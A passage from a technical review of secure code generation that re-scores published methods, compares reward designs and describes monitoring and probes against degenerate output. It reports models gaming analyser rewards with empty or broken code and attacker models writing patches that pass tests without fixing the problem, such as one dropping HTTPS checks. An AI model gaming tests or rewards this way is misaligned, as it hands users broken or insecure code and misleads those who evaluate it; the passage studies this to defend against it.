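The example tests didn't fully protect correctness. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with hidden tests, the loop scored about 8 percentage points below best-of-4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. The two methods showed no clear difference on contest problems published after the models' training data ended. The loss may be specific to HumanEval+, because the models may have seen it in training and score so high on it that they have little room to improve.

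Using analyser reports to choose among more samples can also make results worse. Gemma 4 31B's CWEval score fell once best-of-n used more than four samples, and both Gemma models lost accuracy on HumanEval+ as the number of samples grew. This fits the earlier calculation, in which selecting programs with clean reports also selects for programs that are clean for the wrong reason.

A broader comparison tested 29 published techniques for secure code on Gemma 4 31B. On CyberSecEval, which uses a rule-based detector, 23 of them produced fewer insecure-code detections than best-of-n, but only 6 beat best-of-n on CWEval.

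Kadam's review covers 628 studies, 124 of them on feedback from tools such as analysers, compilers and tests. Most of the feedback loops that didn't require the code to pass tests either made it less correct or didn't measure correctness. In one study that Kadam describes, adding a static-analysis check to repeated revisions raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules didn't detect when the model removed defensive code.

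The review has one author, and Claude Opus 5.5 screened the papers and extracted the data, subject to the author's review. An engineer recoded a sample and disagreed with about one in five of the recorded directions of effect. Cerby, which employs both the author and the engineer, funded the work. The experiments don't depend on the extraction, but they match the number of calls rather than tokens, so some methods may have used more tokens than others. Claude Opus 5.5 was also a tested model and the main judge of maintainability, although a second judge from another company gave broadly similar marks.

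### What human reviewers rejected

Reviewers may still reject a change that an analyser has approved. *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) presents CORE, a tool that revises existing code to satisfy a static analyser, either CodeQL or SonarQube. One language model proposes revisions based on the analyser's recommendations. A second model ranks them using a rubric similar to a developer's criteria for accepting a change, and removes those with unintended changes.

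According to Kadam, reviewers in CORE's user study rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, so passing CodeQL was a poor guide to whether a developer would accept the code. The rejected revisions weren't necessarily broken or insecure, because CORE's CodeQL checks cover code quality in general, and a reviewer might reject a revision for changing something unrelated to the finding.

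## What happens when published secure-code results are scored again

A paper can report high scores for both security and correctness even if few of the model's programs are both secure and correct. Several groups have re-scored published methods by checking each program for both. The share of programs that passed both checks was far lower than the security scores, and often lower than the share for the unmodified models.

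### Good scores on different tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, a short summary of their 2025 study, Dai, Xu and Tao explain that most papers use one dataset to test whether code works and another to test whether it is secure. General coding benchmarks such as HumanEval are too simple to measure security, because nearly every solution is secure. Because the datasets are separate, a model could solve HumanEval's problems properly, answer every security task with an empty function, and score well on both.

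*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, which presents the training method SecCoderX, re-tested the SafeCoder method on the model CodeLlama-7B. With SafeCoder, the share of the model's CyberSecEval programs judged secure rose from 64.5% to 79.1%, but the functionality score on the same tasks fell from 36.3% to 25.9%. The share of HumanEval+ tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. Without the CyberSecEval functionality score, these results would suggest that SafeCoder improved both correctness and security.

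When the functionality and security scores come from the same tasks, they give only a range for the joint rate, which is the share of programs that both work and are secure. If 60% of programs work and 80% are secure, the joint rate is between 40% and 60%. In general, if the separate rates are p and q, the joint rate is between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). This range doesn't necessarily hold when the scores come from different tasks.

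Counting only outputs that compile can also inflate a paper's security score. This stops broken programs from getting credit for a clean report, but it removes them from the denominator. A model that wrote 90 programs that didn't compile and 10 secure ones would score 100%.

### One hundred invented outputs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for tasks like the user lookup, and an analyser flags eight of them. The table shows what the other 92 might contain.

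| Outputs with a clean report | Number |
|---|---|
| Don't parse | 30 |
| Parse, but lack the required function | 12 |
| Have the function, but fail functional tests | 20 |
| Work, but fail a security test | 8 |
| Work and pass the security tests | 22 |

The reported security score is 92%. If the eight programs with findings really are vulnerable, the joint rate is 22%.

Programs that don't work account for 62 points of the 70-point difference, and working programs with a missed flaw account for the other eight. An analyser that caught those eight flaws would still report 84% of programs as clean. Excluding the 30 programs that don't parse would leave 62 clean reports out of 70, or 89%.

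### Joint measures and their denominators

Secure-pass@k, introduced with the CodeGuard+ benchmark, counts a program only if it passes every unit test and has no detected vulnerability. The k is the number of attempts the model gets at each task. If the model writes n programs for a task and c of them qualify, the usual estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts qualifies is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

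where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final score is the average over all tasks. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so the denominator includes every output, broken or not. A larger k gives a much higher score. If two of ten programs for the lookup qualify, the score is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. The larger figure is useful only if someone can tell which of the five programs is the good one.

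*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests what a program does when it runs. Its measure, func-sec@k, counts a program only if it passes both the functional and the security tests. With one attempt, the score is again a share of all outputs. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which tracks models' results on the benchmark, a program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely when given an attack input, so code that merely resembles a vulnerable pattern doesn't fail.

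SecCoderX's evaluation uses the effective safety rate (ESR), which gives partial credit for function:

ESR = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ · sᵢ

N is the number of prompts, and each prompt has one program. The security score sᵢ is 1 if the benchmark's checker marks program i as secure and 0 otherwise. On CWEval, fᵢ is the share of functional tests that the program passes. CyberSecEval has no such tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, rates each program's functionality from 0 to 5, and the evaluation rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

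Dai and colleagues consider secure-pass@k too strict, because a developer may still find a program useful if it lacks only a few simple lines. Their alternative, SAFE@k, replaces fᵢ with

(e^t − 1) / (e − 1),

where t is the share of tests passed. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.5 under ESR but only about 0.38 under SAFE.

The next table applies these measures to the 100 invented outputs, assuming that the 20 programs that fail functional tests each pass half the tests and that the 42 without a usable function pass none. The eight programs with findings score 0 for security on every measure.

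| Measure | Security judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reports | Analyser | 92% |
| Clean reports among programs that parse | Analyser | 89% |
| ESR | Analyser | 40% |
| SAFE@1 | Analyser | 38% |
| Secure-pass@1 | Analyser | 30% |
| Func-sec@1 | Security tests | 22% |

For 100 programs, an ESR of 40% can come from 40 perfect programs or from 80 secure programs that each pass half their tests, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the programs are usable. Reporting secure-pass@1 or func-sec@1 alongside ESR avoids this ambiguity.

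### SVEN on the CodeGuard+ benchmark

An early re-scoring of SVEN used CodeGuard+, a benchmark with 91 tasks that shares its name with the decoding method Dai and colleagues examined. SVEN steers a model towards secure code by placing a learned prefix before the prompt. Its security rate was 71.91%, but its secure-pass@1 was 29.14%. Part of the difference may come from a change of denominator, since secure-pass@1 counts every output.

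### Three analysers on the same programs

The choice of analyser can change a security score as much as the choice of method. Dai and colleagues ran CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit on the same programs, which Qwen2.5-Coder had written with SafeCoder for the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench. The security score was 0.9877 with CodeQL, 0.6535 with Bearer and 0.7482 with Bandit. These scores imply that CodeQL flagged 14 programs, Bearer 395 and Bandit 287.

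Much of Bearer's total may come from one type of weakness, CWE-327 (the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm), which it reported 200 times. Such a finding may be a false alarm if the program uses the algorithm only for something like a checksum, so the strictest analyser isn't necessarily the most accurate.

If a program has to satisfy all three analysers, the score must be between 39% and 65%, depending on how much their findings overlap. Dai and colleagues used this stricter rule when they calculated secure-pass@1.

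Analysers can also give opposite results on whether a method helps. With DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral on one dataset, PromSec's Bandit-guided loop produced programs that Bandit scored as more secure than those from the unmodified models, while Bearer scored them as less secure. This could mean that PromSec fits its output to Bandit's rules, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same dataset, PromSec slightly lowered Bandit's score, from 0.8132 to 0.8043.

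### Cleaner programs, but fewer that work

With GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench, PromSec achieved a real reduction in findings, but the joint rate still fell. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the default model in PromSec's original evaluation, so using it shouldn't have put the method at a disadvantage.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No Bearer findings | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No Bandit findings | 75.4% | 84.7% |
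| Passes every test | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes every test, with no findings | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Among the programs that worked, the share with no findings rose from 63% to 77%, so PromSec did more than produce broken code. But it reduced the number of working programs so much that the number that both worked and had no findings fell by about a quarter. With GPT-4o, the share of programs that met both conditions fell only from 37.7% to 35.6%.

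Dai and colleagues also compared programs task by task. On BigCodeBench, when the unmodified model's program worked but had a finding, the modified model's program was clean but broken in about 10% of cases, on average across models and methods. When the unmodified model's program was both working and clean, the modified model's program was clean but broken in 42% of cases. The figures on SecCodePLT+, their other dataset, were 12% and 35%.

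Removing flagged code can't explain the losses among programs that were already clean, because the analysers had flagged nothing in them. General damage to the model's coding ability seems a better explanation. Some of these programs might also have failed if the unmodified model had tried again, so a second sample from it would be a useful control.

The methods can also introduce new vulnerabilities. With PromSec, 24% of DeepSeek-Coder's working, clean programs on SecCodePLT+ still worked but now had a finding. In another case, a model first copied a spreadsheet safely through a data-handling library, but with CodeGuard+ it built a shell command from the file names, which allows command injection.

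### An audit that found 7 to 22 times as many clean reports

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-scored SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both function and security. They included refusals and empty responses in the total but didn't count them as secure, so missing output couldn't inflate the scores.

The table shows the published rates as percentages of all expected outputs. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the smallest and largest possible share of CodeQL's clean reports that went to programs that couldn't run correctly.

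| Method | Clean in CodeQL | Clean in Bandit | Works and secure | Doesn't run correctly | Clean in CodeQL, but doesn't run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 50–69% of clean outputs |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% | 44–57% of clean outputs |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% | 59–61% of clean outputs |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. They divided CodeQL's clean rate by the joint rate, which gives 7.4 for PromSec and 21.6 for SafeCoder. But this ratio doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed, because even a perfect analyser would have a high ratio if most of the programs it examined were harmless but broken.

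They also say that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs were non-functional, but those percentages are shares of all expected outputs, not of the outputs an analyser classified as secure. The correct share must be at least 44% for every method, so the mistake understates the problem.

Two of the PromSec programs illustrate these failures. One task was to write a function that reads data from a web request object. PromSec's version treated the object as a dictionary and crashed as soon as the test called it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the program as secure. The other task was to write a function called `create_private_key`. PromSec produced a script that created a key correctly but never defined the function, so the tests couldn't call it.

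PromSec's clean rate rose even higher when Tessa and colleagues changed the prompts. When they reversed security advice, for example turning "validate inputs" into "disable input validation", CodeQL reported nothing on 99.4% of outputs, but 70.8% didn't run correctly and only 3.1% were both working and secure. When they rewrote the instructions as a beginner's informal questions, CodeQL reported nothing on 99.6%, while 76.0% didn't run correctly and 4.8% were both working and secure.

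In a separate test with PromSec's original scoring, every change to the prompt raised the Bandit-based security score. Adding 200 lines of unused code inside functions raised it from 88% to 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that confusing input triggers more rounds of repair, giving the loop more chances to remove findings. They didn't test the programs in that comparison, so the higher score could reflect better repairs, more broken code or both.

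In the audit, Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter joint rate, which requires a program to satisfy CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests, but these figures look wrong. The joint rate should be no higher than the rate for the unit tests alone, yet it is higher for all three methods (10.2% compared with 3.0% for SafeCoder). The joint rates for SVEN and SafeCoder nearly match the rates for GPT-4o alone, so the calculation may have left out the tests. The unit-test rates seem safer to use.

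### Earlier methods under the effective safety rate

SecCoderX's evaluation compared unmodified models with models modified by SafeCoder or by ProSec, which trains on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. CyberSecEval's detector and CWEval's tests gave opposite results for these methods. In the table, each arrow goes from the unmodified model's score to the modified model's score, and ESR is the average over the two benchmarks.

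| Model | Method | Secure on CyberSecEval | Secure on CWEval | ESR | Relative fall in ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | ProSec | 64.5% → 77.0% | 23.5% → 16.0% | 20.0% → 11.6% | 42% |
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 64.5% → 79.1% | 23.5% → 21.0% | 20.0% → 17.2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | ProSec | 62.4% → 71.7% | 32.8% → 14.6% | 28.4% → 13.1% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | SafeCoder | 62.4% → 70.2% | 32.8% → 18.6% | 28.4% → 19.5% | 31% |
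| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | ProSec | 61.5% → 69.3% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 32.5% → 20.5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SafeCoder | 61.5% → 67.9% | 33.6% → 19.5% | 32.5% → 20.2% | 38% |

The security score rose in all six comparisons on CyberSecEval and fell in all six on CWEval. The paper claims that earlier methods lower the ESR by 14% to 54%. These are relative falls, equivalent to 2.8 to 15.4 percentage points.

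The opposite results are probably due in large part to broken code. For the unmodified 7B Qwen model, the security score on CWEval (33.6%) is almost the same as the ESR (32.9%), so nearly every program that counted as secure also worked. On CyberSecEval, the security score is almost twice the ESR. A method that breaks programs therefore loses credit for security on CWEval but may keep it on CyberSecEval.

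The evaluation has some weaknesses. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* promotes a rival method, and half of its ESR average depends on a language model's rating of whether code works. The CWEval results are more convincing because they come from executed tests, and ESR also fell in all six CWEval comparisons.

### Why lower scores don't prove reward hacking

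Re-scoring can show that a published security score counted broken or insecure programs as successes. SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec don't train the language model on a reward from an analyser, so re-scoring their results can't show that a model learned to write such programs to earn that reward.

Tessa and colleagues nevertheless write that methods "have learned to game evaluation metrics". Their results don't support such a strong claim. The audit doesn't give joint scores for the unmodified models, so it can't show how much broken code the methods added. The older CodeGen models they used with SVEN solve at most 18.6% of HumanEval tasks on the first attempt even without SVEN, so one would expect low joint scores on harder tasks anyway.

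Dai and colleagues' comparisons with unmodified models come closer to establishing a cause, because the tasks stay the same and only the method changes. They suggest that the methods damage working code, but don't show whether the damage came from pursuing clean analyser reports, limited training data or an awkward decoding rule.

### When the tests are incomplete

Functional and security tests are imperfect too, so re-scoring may only replace one flawed measure with another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* acknowledges the limits of its functional tests by calling code that passes them "functionally plausible" instead of correct.

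When tests are missing, the joint rate is usually too high, because faulty programs such as the lookup that ignores the visitor's name still pass. If three of the 22 programs counted as good in the invented example have faults that the tests miss, the true joint rate is 19%, and the reported 92% is even more misleading.

Security is harder to test, because a program's output may not show whether an attack succeeded. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for function and security, gives the example of two programs that receive a forbidden file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the vulnerable program opens the file before failing, while the secure one rejects the path without opening the file. A test that compares only the outputs would pass both. To tell them apart, a test would have to check whether the program opened the file.

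Tests can also reject good code. *DualGauge* notes that a program may return an unexpected output and still block an attack, and overly strict functional tests can reject correct programs too. On SecCodePLT+, GPT-4o passed every test on only 8.7% of tasks, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the dataset's difficulty. They inspected the inputs and corrected problematic tests by hand, but because they derived the tests from reference solutions, some may still require details that the prompt never specified.

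These errors make the joint rate too low, but they affect the unmodified model too. Comparisons between a model and its modified version are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, unless the method changes something harmless that the tests reject.

### What a second analyser adds

A second analyser helps only with vulnerabilities that the first one misses. Two analysers that each catch half of the flaws in a set of programs will together miss a quarter if they miss flaws independently, but still half if their rules are the same.

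Dai and colleagues hand-checked programs that Mistral generated with SVEN and compared CodeQL's results with those of two other analysers and two language models.

| Judge | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | False alarms (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Together, the three analysers must have caught between 9 and 14 of the vulnerable programs, depending on how much their findings overlapped, so at least seven passed all three. Different tools can fail to detect the same flaws, such as the missing checks that *SPLASH* describes.

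Llama flagged every vulnerable program only because it flagged every program. This is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's results in the audit by Tessa and colleagues. GPT-4o's secure rates were much closer to the unit-test rates than CodeQL's were, but a model that flags almost every program will also produce a low secure rate, without identifying which programs are broken.

Adding analysers can also increase false alarms without making the verdict much more informative. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 75.5% to 89.6% of the working programs, depending on the model. But flagged programs were only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as working programs in general. The analysers may be more informative on tasks that were not selected based on the analysers' findings.

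A second analyser helps even less with programs that don't work, such as 62 of the 92 clean outputs in the invented example. Only a parse check and functional tests would reliably remove those.

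## Reward gates and monitoring that guard against the failure

A reward that includes functional tests may still give the model credit for an empty file, depending on how it combines the test results with the analyser's report.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Let S be 1 if the analyser reports no findings and 0 otherwise, and let F be the share of functional tests that a program passes. A developer could use

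- an equal-weight sum, ½S + ½F,
- the same sum with a score of −1 for any program that doesn't run, as in ReaL, or
- a gate, which gives 0 unless the program passes every test and then gives ½ + ½S.

The table applies them to four versions of the user lookup. It assumes that the analyser flags the injectable version, the tests contain no attacks, the training system treats an unparsed file as clean, and the sandbox (the isolated environment that runs the programs) counts an empty file as having run. The figures in brackets are the GRPO advantages if the four outputs form one group.

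| Output | Sum | Sum with penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired lookup | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Injectable lookup | 0.5 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.33) | 0.5 (+0.30) |
| Empty file | 0.5 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.33) | 0 (−0.90) |
| Missing bracket | 0.5 (−0.58) | −1 (−1.67) | 0 (−0.90) |

Under the sum, an empty program and a working but insecure one each earn 0.5. The penalty stops only the broken syntax. In this group it even makes empty files more likely, because the −1 pulls the average reward below the empty file's reward.

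The gate gives the empty file no reward, but a weak model may then rarely earn any. Yao and colleagues' untrained 0.5B model passed the functional tests on 12.8% of SecCodePLT+ tasks. If every task were equally hard, about a third of groups of eight programs would contain none that passed (0.872⁸ ≈ 0.33) and so provide no training signal.

A gate can also discourage repairs. Suppose a working program with a finding earns v, and an attempt to repair it succeeds with probability s and otherwise breaks it. The attempt has an expected reward of s, so it raises the expected reward only if s is greater than v. With v at 0.5, a model like Qwen2.5-72B, which broke far more programs than it repaired when Steering told it to remove `eval`, would earn more by leaving the flaw alone. Under the sum, a clean but broken program still earns 0.5, so a failed repair doesn't lower the reward.

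Setting v to 0 removes this disincentive, but then working programs that trigger false alarms, which were common on RiskyPy, also get no reward. A low value such as 0.2 may be a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tested one.

Kadam's training of two Gemma models is the closest published test of a gate. It reduced analyser findings without clearly changing the joint rates. No published experiment seems to compare a summed reward with a gated one while keeping everything else the same.

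### Training for security without tests

A gate needs tests for every training prompt, and developers often don't have them. Three papers from 2026 describe other ways to discourage useless output. *SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds up the results of several automatic checks. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* introduces SecCoderX, which replaces the analyser with a trained vulnerability detector. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Its training method, SRCode, uses data from the Vul2Safe framework.

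None of the three runs functional tests when it trains for security. They differ in whether the evaluator is independent of the training.

| Method | Security signal in training | Evaluator of security | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthFix | Semgrep | Semgrep | No |
| SecCoderX | A learned vulnerability detector | CWEval's tests and CyberSecEval's detector | Yes |
| SRCode | Labels from a larger model | CWEval's tests, CyberSecEval's detector and CodeQL | Yes, except CodeQL, which filtered the training data |

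### SynthFix and its composite score

SynthFix trains models to repair existing code. Its reward is a weighted sum of separate scores, which cover

- whether the patch parses,
- how closely its control flow and data flow match a reference repair,
- whether a linter, a tool that checks code for common mistakes, reports any problems,
- how many vulnerability patterns Semgrep matches,
- what share of the public tests it passes, if there are any, and
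- whether it makes edits typical of repairs, such as adding bounds checks or error handling.

An empty file would do well on the parse, linter and Semgrep scores and badly on the others. Without tests, it could outscore a genuine attempt that still has a finding, depending on the weights. A model might also get the score for typical repairs by adding checks that do nothing.

Zhang and colleagues measured security on only 16 held-out programs, so each program counts for 6.25 percentage points. They compared five models after supervised fine-tuning, after training that used only the reward in its second stage, and with the full system. Semgrep no longer flagged the vulnerability in 14 to 16 programs after supervised training, 13 to 15 after reward-only training, and 15 or 16 with the full system. On this measure, reward-only training matched supervised training with three models and did worse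 with the other two.

The full system also generates 16 candidate patches per bug and picks one using the same kinds of checks. This selection seems to account for most of the improvement. On CodeFlaws, a set of faulty C programs with tests, a 1.3B model solved 45 of 389 tasks after supervised training and 41 with reward-only training. The full system solved 50 without selection and 66 with it.

The gains on CodeFlaws come from held-out tests, so they are good evidence of better repairs. The security gains are much weaker evidence, because a patch that deleted the vulnerable code or hid the flaw from Semgrep's rules could count as a success.

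### SecCoderX and its learned detector

SecCoderX's detector is an 8B model that receives a program and the CWE category its prompt is likely to provoke, reasons about the code, and classifies it as vulnerable or not. On average across four benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. It doesn't need compilable code and can consider weaknesses that no analyser rule covers. But if a prompt for a database lookup is labelled CWE-89, the detector checks for SQL injection and may not flag a missing authorisation check.

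The comparison with the starting model's program, which is meant to discourage empty code, enters the reward through the length and similarity terms. The reward equals

format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity).

The format score is 1 if the code is between Markdown markers. The security score is 2 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program has at most 30% fewer or 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it has lost more than 30% but less than half of its lines, and −2 if it has lost at least half or grown by more than 50%. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original's syntax tree the new program keeps.

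The table assumes that the starting model wrote the six-line injectable lookup, that the detector is right, and that both repaired versions have a similarity of 0.9.

| Output | Security | Length | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired lookup | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Injectable lookup, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty file | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Repaired lookup with four more lines that check permissions | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −6.6 |

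The reward handles the empty file correctly, but it gives the safest program the lowest score. When the length score is negative, the last term adds a penalty for similarity. This mostly affects short functions, where a few added lines are a large share of the total.

The reward also doesn't require code to parse. A program that is the right length and passes the detector earns at least 6 even if it is missing a bracket. That is three times the reward for the lookup that works but is open to injection.

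*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* reports the effect of removing one reward term at a time from training. The figures are changes in percentage points relative to the full reward, averaged over CWEval and CyberSecEval.

| Term left out | Secure | Functional | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detector | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
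| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |

Functionality rose slightly when the length term was removed, which suggests that this term wasn't the only thing preventing empty code. The similarity term may have been enough to prevent it, or this model may never have been likely to write empty code. No run removed both terms together, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

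SecCoderX raised the effective safety rate on CWEval, whose tests played no part in the reward, from 30.4% to 34.3% for the 3B Qwen model and from 32.9% to 34.3% for the 7B one, but lowered it from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B. The gains on CyberSecEval were larger on average, at 3.0 to 5.3 points, but a language model judged whether the code worked. SecCoderX therefore avoids the large losses of earlier methods, but its improvement on executed tests is modest at best.

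### SRCode and its token rewards

An all-or-nothing reward treats every token in a program alike, even if only one line matters for security. In SRCode, a much larger teacher model reads each program and lists the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a bounds check. Each of these tokens gets a reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the program loses up to 0.2 in total, spread evenly over all its tokens. A separate reward model adds another score.

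An empty file contains no security tokens, so it earns no bonus for being clean. But a single marked token can cancel the largest possible penalty. A program with ten marked tokens and a serious vulnerability would earn 10 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.8 from this part of the reward, more than a short, safe program that needs no checks. In principle, a model could raise its score by adding unnecessary checks.

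Quan and colleagues trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder with different parts of the method.

| Training | Works and secure (CWEval, C and C++) | No CodeQL findings (CodeLMSec) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% |
| PPO without token rewards | 26.9% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% |

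PPO without token rewards raised the share of clean reports by 8.6 points, while the joint rate fell by two points. The CodeQL column also excludes invalid programs from the denominator. Quan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write more conservative output. In one example, the task was to return −1 for an invalid index, but the model trained without token rewards wrote code that ended the program.

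Token rewards raised the joint rate from 30.8% to 38.5% on CWEval, whose tests are independent of the teacher. The scores in this column are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make the gain only four tasks.

### Models can game tests too

A gate makes the whole reward depend on the tests, which increases the incentive to write programs that pass them without doing the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often existing tests accept such programs.

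The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with tests and a reference patch, the fix the developers adopted. The audit had four steps.

1. An attacker model saw the problem, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It proposed up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem.
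2. The benchmark's own software ran the patches that the attacker was confident about.
3. A text comparison removed passing patches that merely copied the reference.
4. Another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran it on both patches and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch gave different results from the reference.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, lacked the last two steps and reported that 14 tasks (28.6%) were hackable. In 3 of them, the attacker's only passing patches were the correct fix. Excluding those 3 lowers the rate to 22.4%, but the rate depends heavily on the attacker.

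| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Different result on an input that the problem describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rows for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The bottom row is closest to training conditions, where a model wouldn't see the reference, although it also wouldn't be told to cheat. The last column is the safest measure, because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

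The check against the reference matters most when the attacker hasn't seen it. In that setting, 28 of 91 passing patches were the correct fix, so counting every pass as an exploit would have overstated the number of exploits.

Rajan also examined training data from the SWE-smith project, which fine-tuned a 32B model on records of coding sessions and kept a record only if its final patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that could be compared with the reference, 19.4% behaved differently on an input that the problem described. A model reviewed these cases without human labels and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. The rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how many reviewers had to agree.

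Some of the wrong patches affect security directly. One, for a service that issues login tokens, dropped the checks that connections use HTTPS. In an attack on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, Sonnet 5.5 wrote a security option that should have rejected untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests. A gate built on those tests would have let both patches through, and an analyser could detect either one only if it had a matching rule.

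Weak tests don't necessarily ruin training. Rajan makes no claim about their effect but cites a preregistered GRPO experiment in which leaky tests changed held-out results by only 0.20 points. It still seems sensible to keep some tests out of the reward and use them only to monitor the model.

Adding more tests isn't a reliable solution unless someone checks them. When a language model wrote tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch, so they would have penalised correct code. A model that judged whether tests blocked the exploits was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the code. A developer should therefore run each new security test for the lookup to confirm that the repaired version passes and the injectable version fails.

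### Probes before training

A developer can find the cheapest exploits before training by giving the reward some deliberately bad outputs. With a gated reward, all of them should earn the minimum:

```python
probes = {
    "empty file": "",
    "comment": "# Look up a user by name.",
    "stub": "def find_user():\n    pass",
    "syntax error": "def find_user(:",
}
for name, code in probes.items():
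    assert reward(code) == MINIMUM, name
assert reward(REPAIRED) > reward(INJECTABLE)
```

The probes should go through the same extraction script, sandbox and analyser as the model's real responses, because the mistake may be in any of them. The empty file tests whether the sandbox counts it as having run, and the syntax error tests whether the system treats unanalysed code as clean. The stub tests whether the reward requires more than the function's name.

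The last line of the script checks that the analyser finds the flaw. The `replace` and `# nosec` versions of the lookup are worth adding because both work and hide the injection. A probe that simulates an analyser crash would also be useful.

These probes take minutes and would have exposed flaws in several published rewards, including SecureCodeRL's staged reward. But a reward that passes them can still have gaps that appear only during training.

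### Warning signs during training

Monitoring can follow the same steps at every checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that the training doesn't use, and record the starting model's results on them.
2. At each checkpoint, generate new answers to the same prompts with the same settings.
3. Record the reward and the measures in the table below.
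4. If the reward rises while one of the other measures gets worse, read a random sample of the clean outputs.
5. If the sample contains degenerate or deceptive code, pause the run, correct the reward and add the example to the probes.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that parse | Falls | A length limit cuts off answers |
| Median length of the code | Falls sharply | The model stops writing unnecessary code |
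| Share with the required function | Falls | The model uses a different name |
| Held-out functional tests | Fewer programs pass | Training damages the model in general |
| Findings from a second analyser | Rise, or stay level while the first analyser's fall | The second analyser raises more false alarms |

The first three measures add almost no overhead and should detect empty, truncated or missing code. They can't detect a lookup that ignores the visitor's name, which is why held-out tests matter. Neither these measures nor the tests detect a hidden injection, and running a few working exploits is a better check for that than adding a second analyser.

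A small sample is enough to reveal a common problem. If 10% of the clean outputs are degenerate, a random sample of 30 will include at least one degenerate output about 96% of the time. If only 1% are, the chance falls to 26%, so reading random samples is a poor way to catch the failure early. Reading the shortest outputs first would help find empty code but not hidden flaws.

Recording the same measures in a comparison run without the analyser reward helps to rule out the innocent causes.

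### Predicting the onset of reward hacking

A developer may also want to know in advance which training settings are risky. In *SIMHACK*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step where at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems with two deliberate loopholes.

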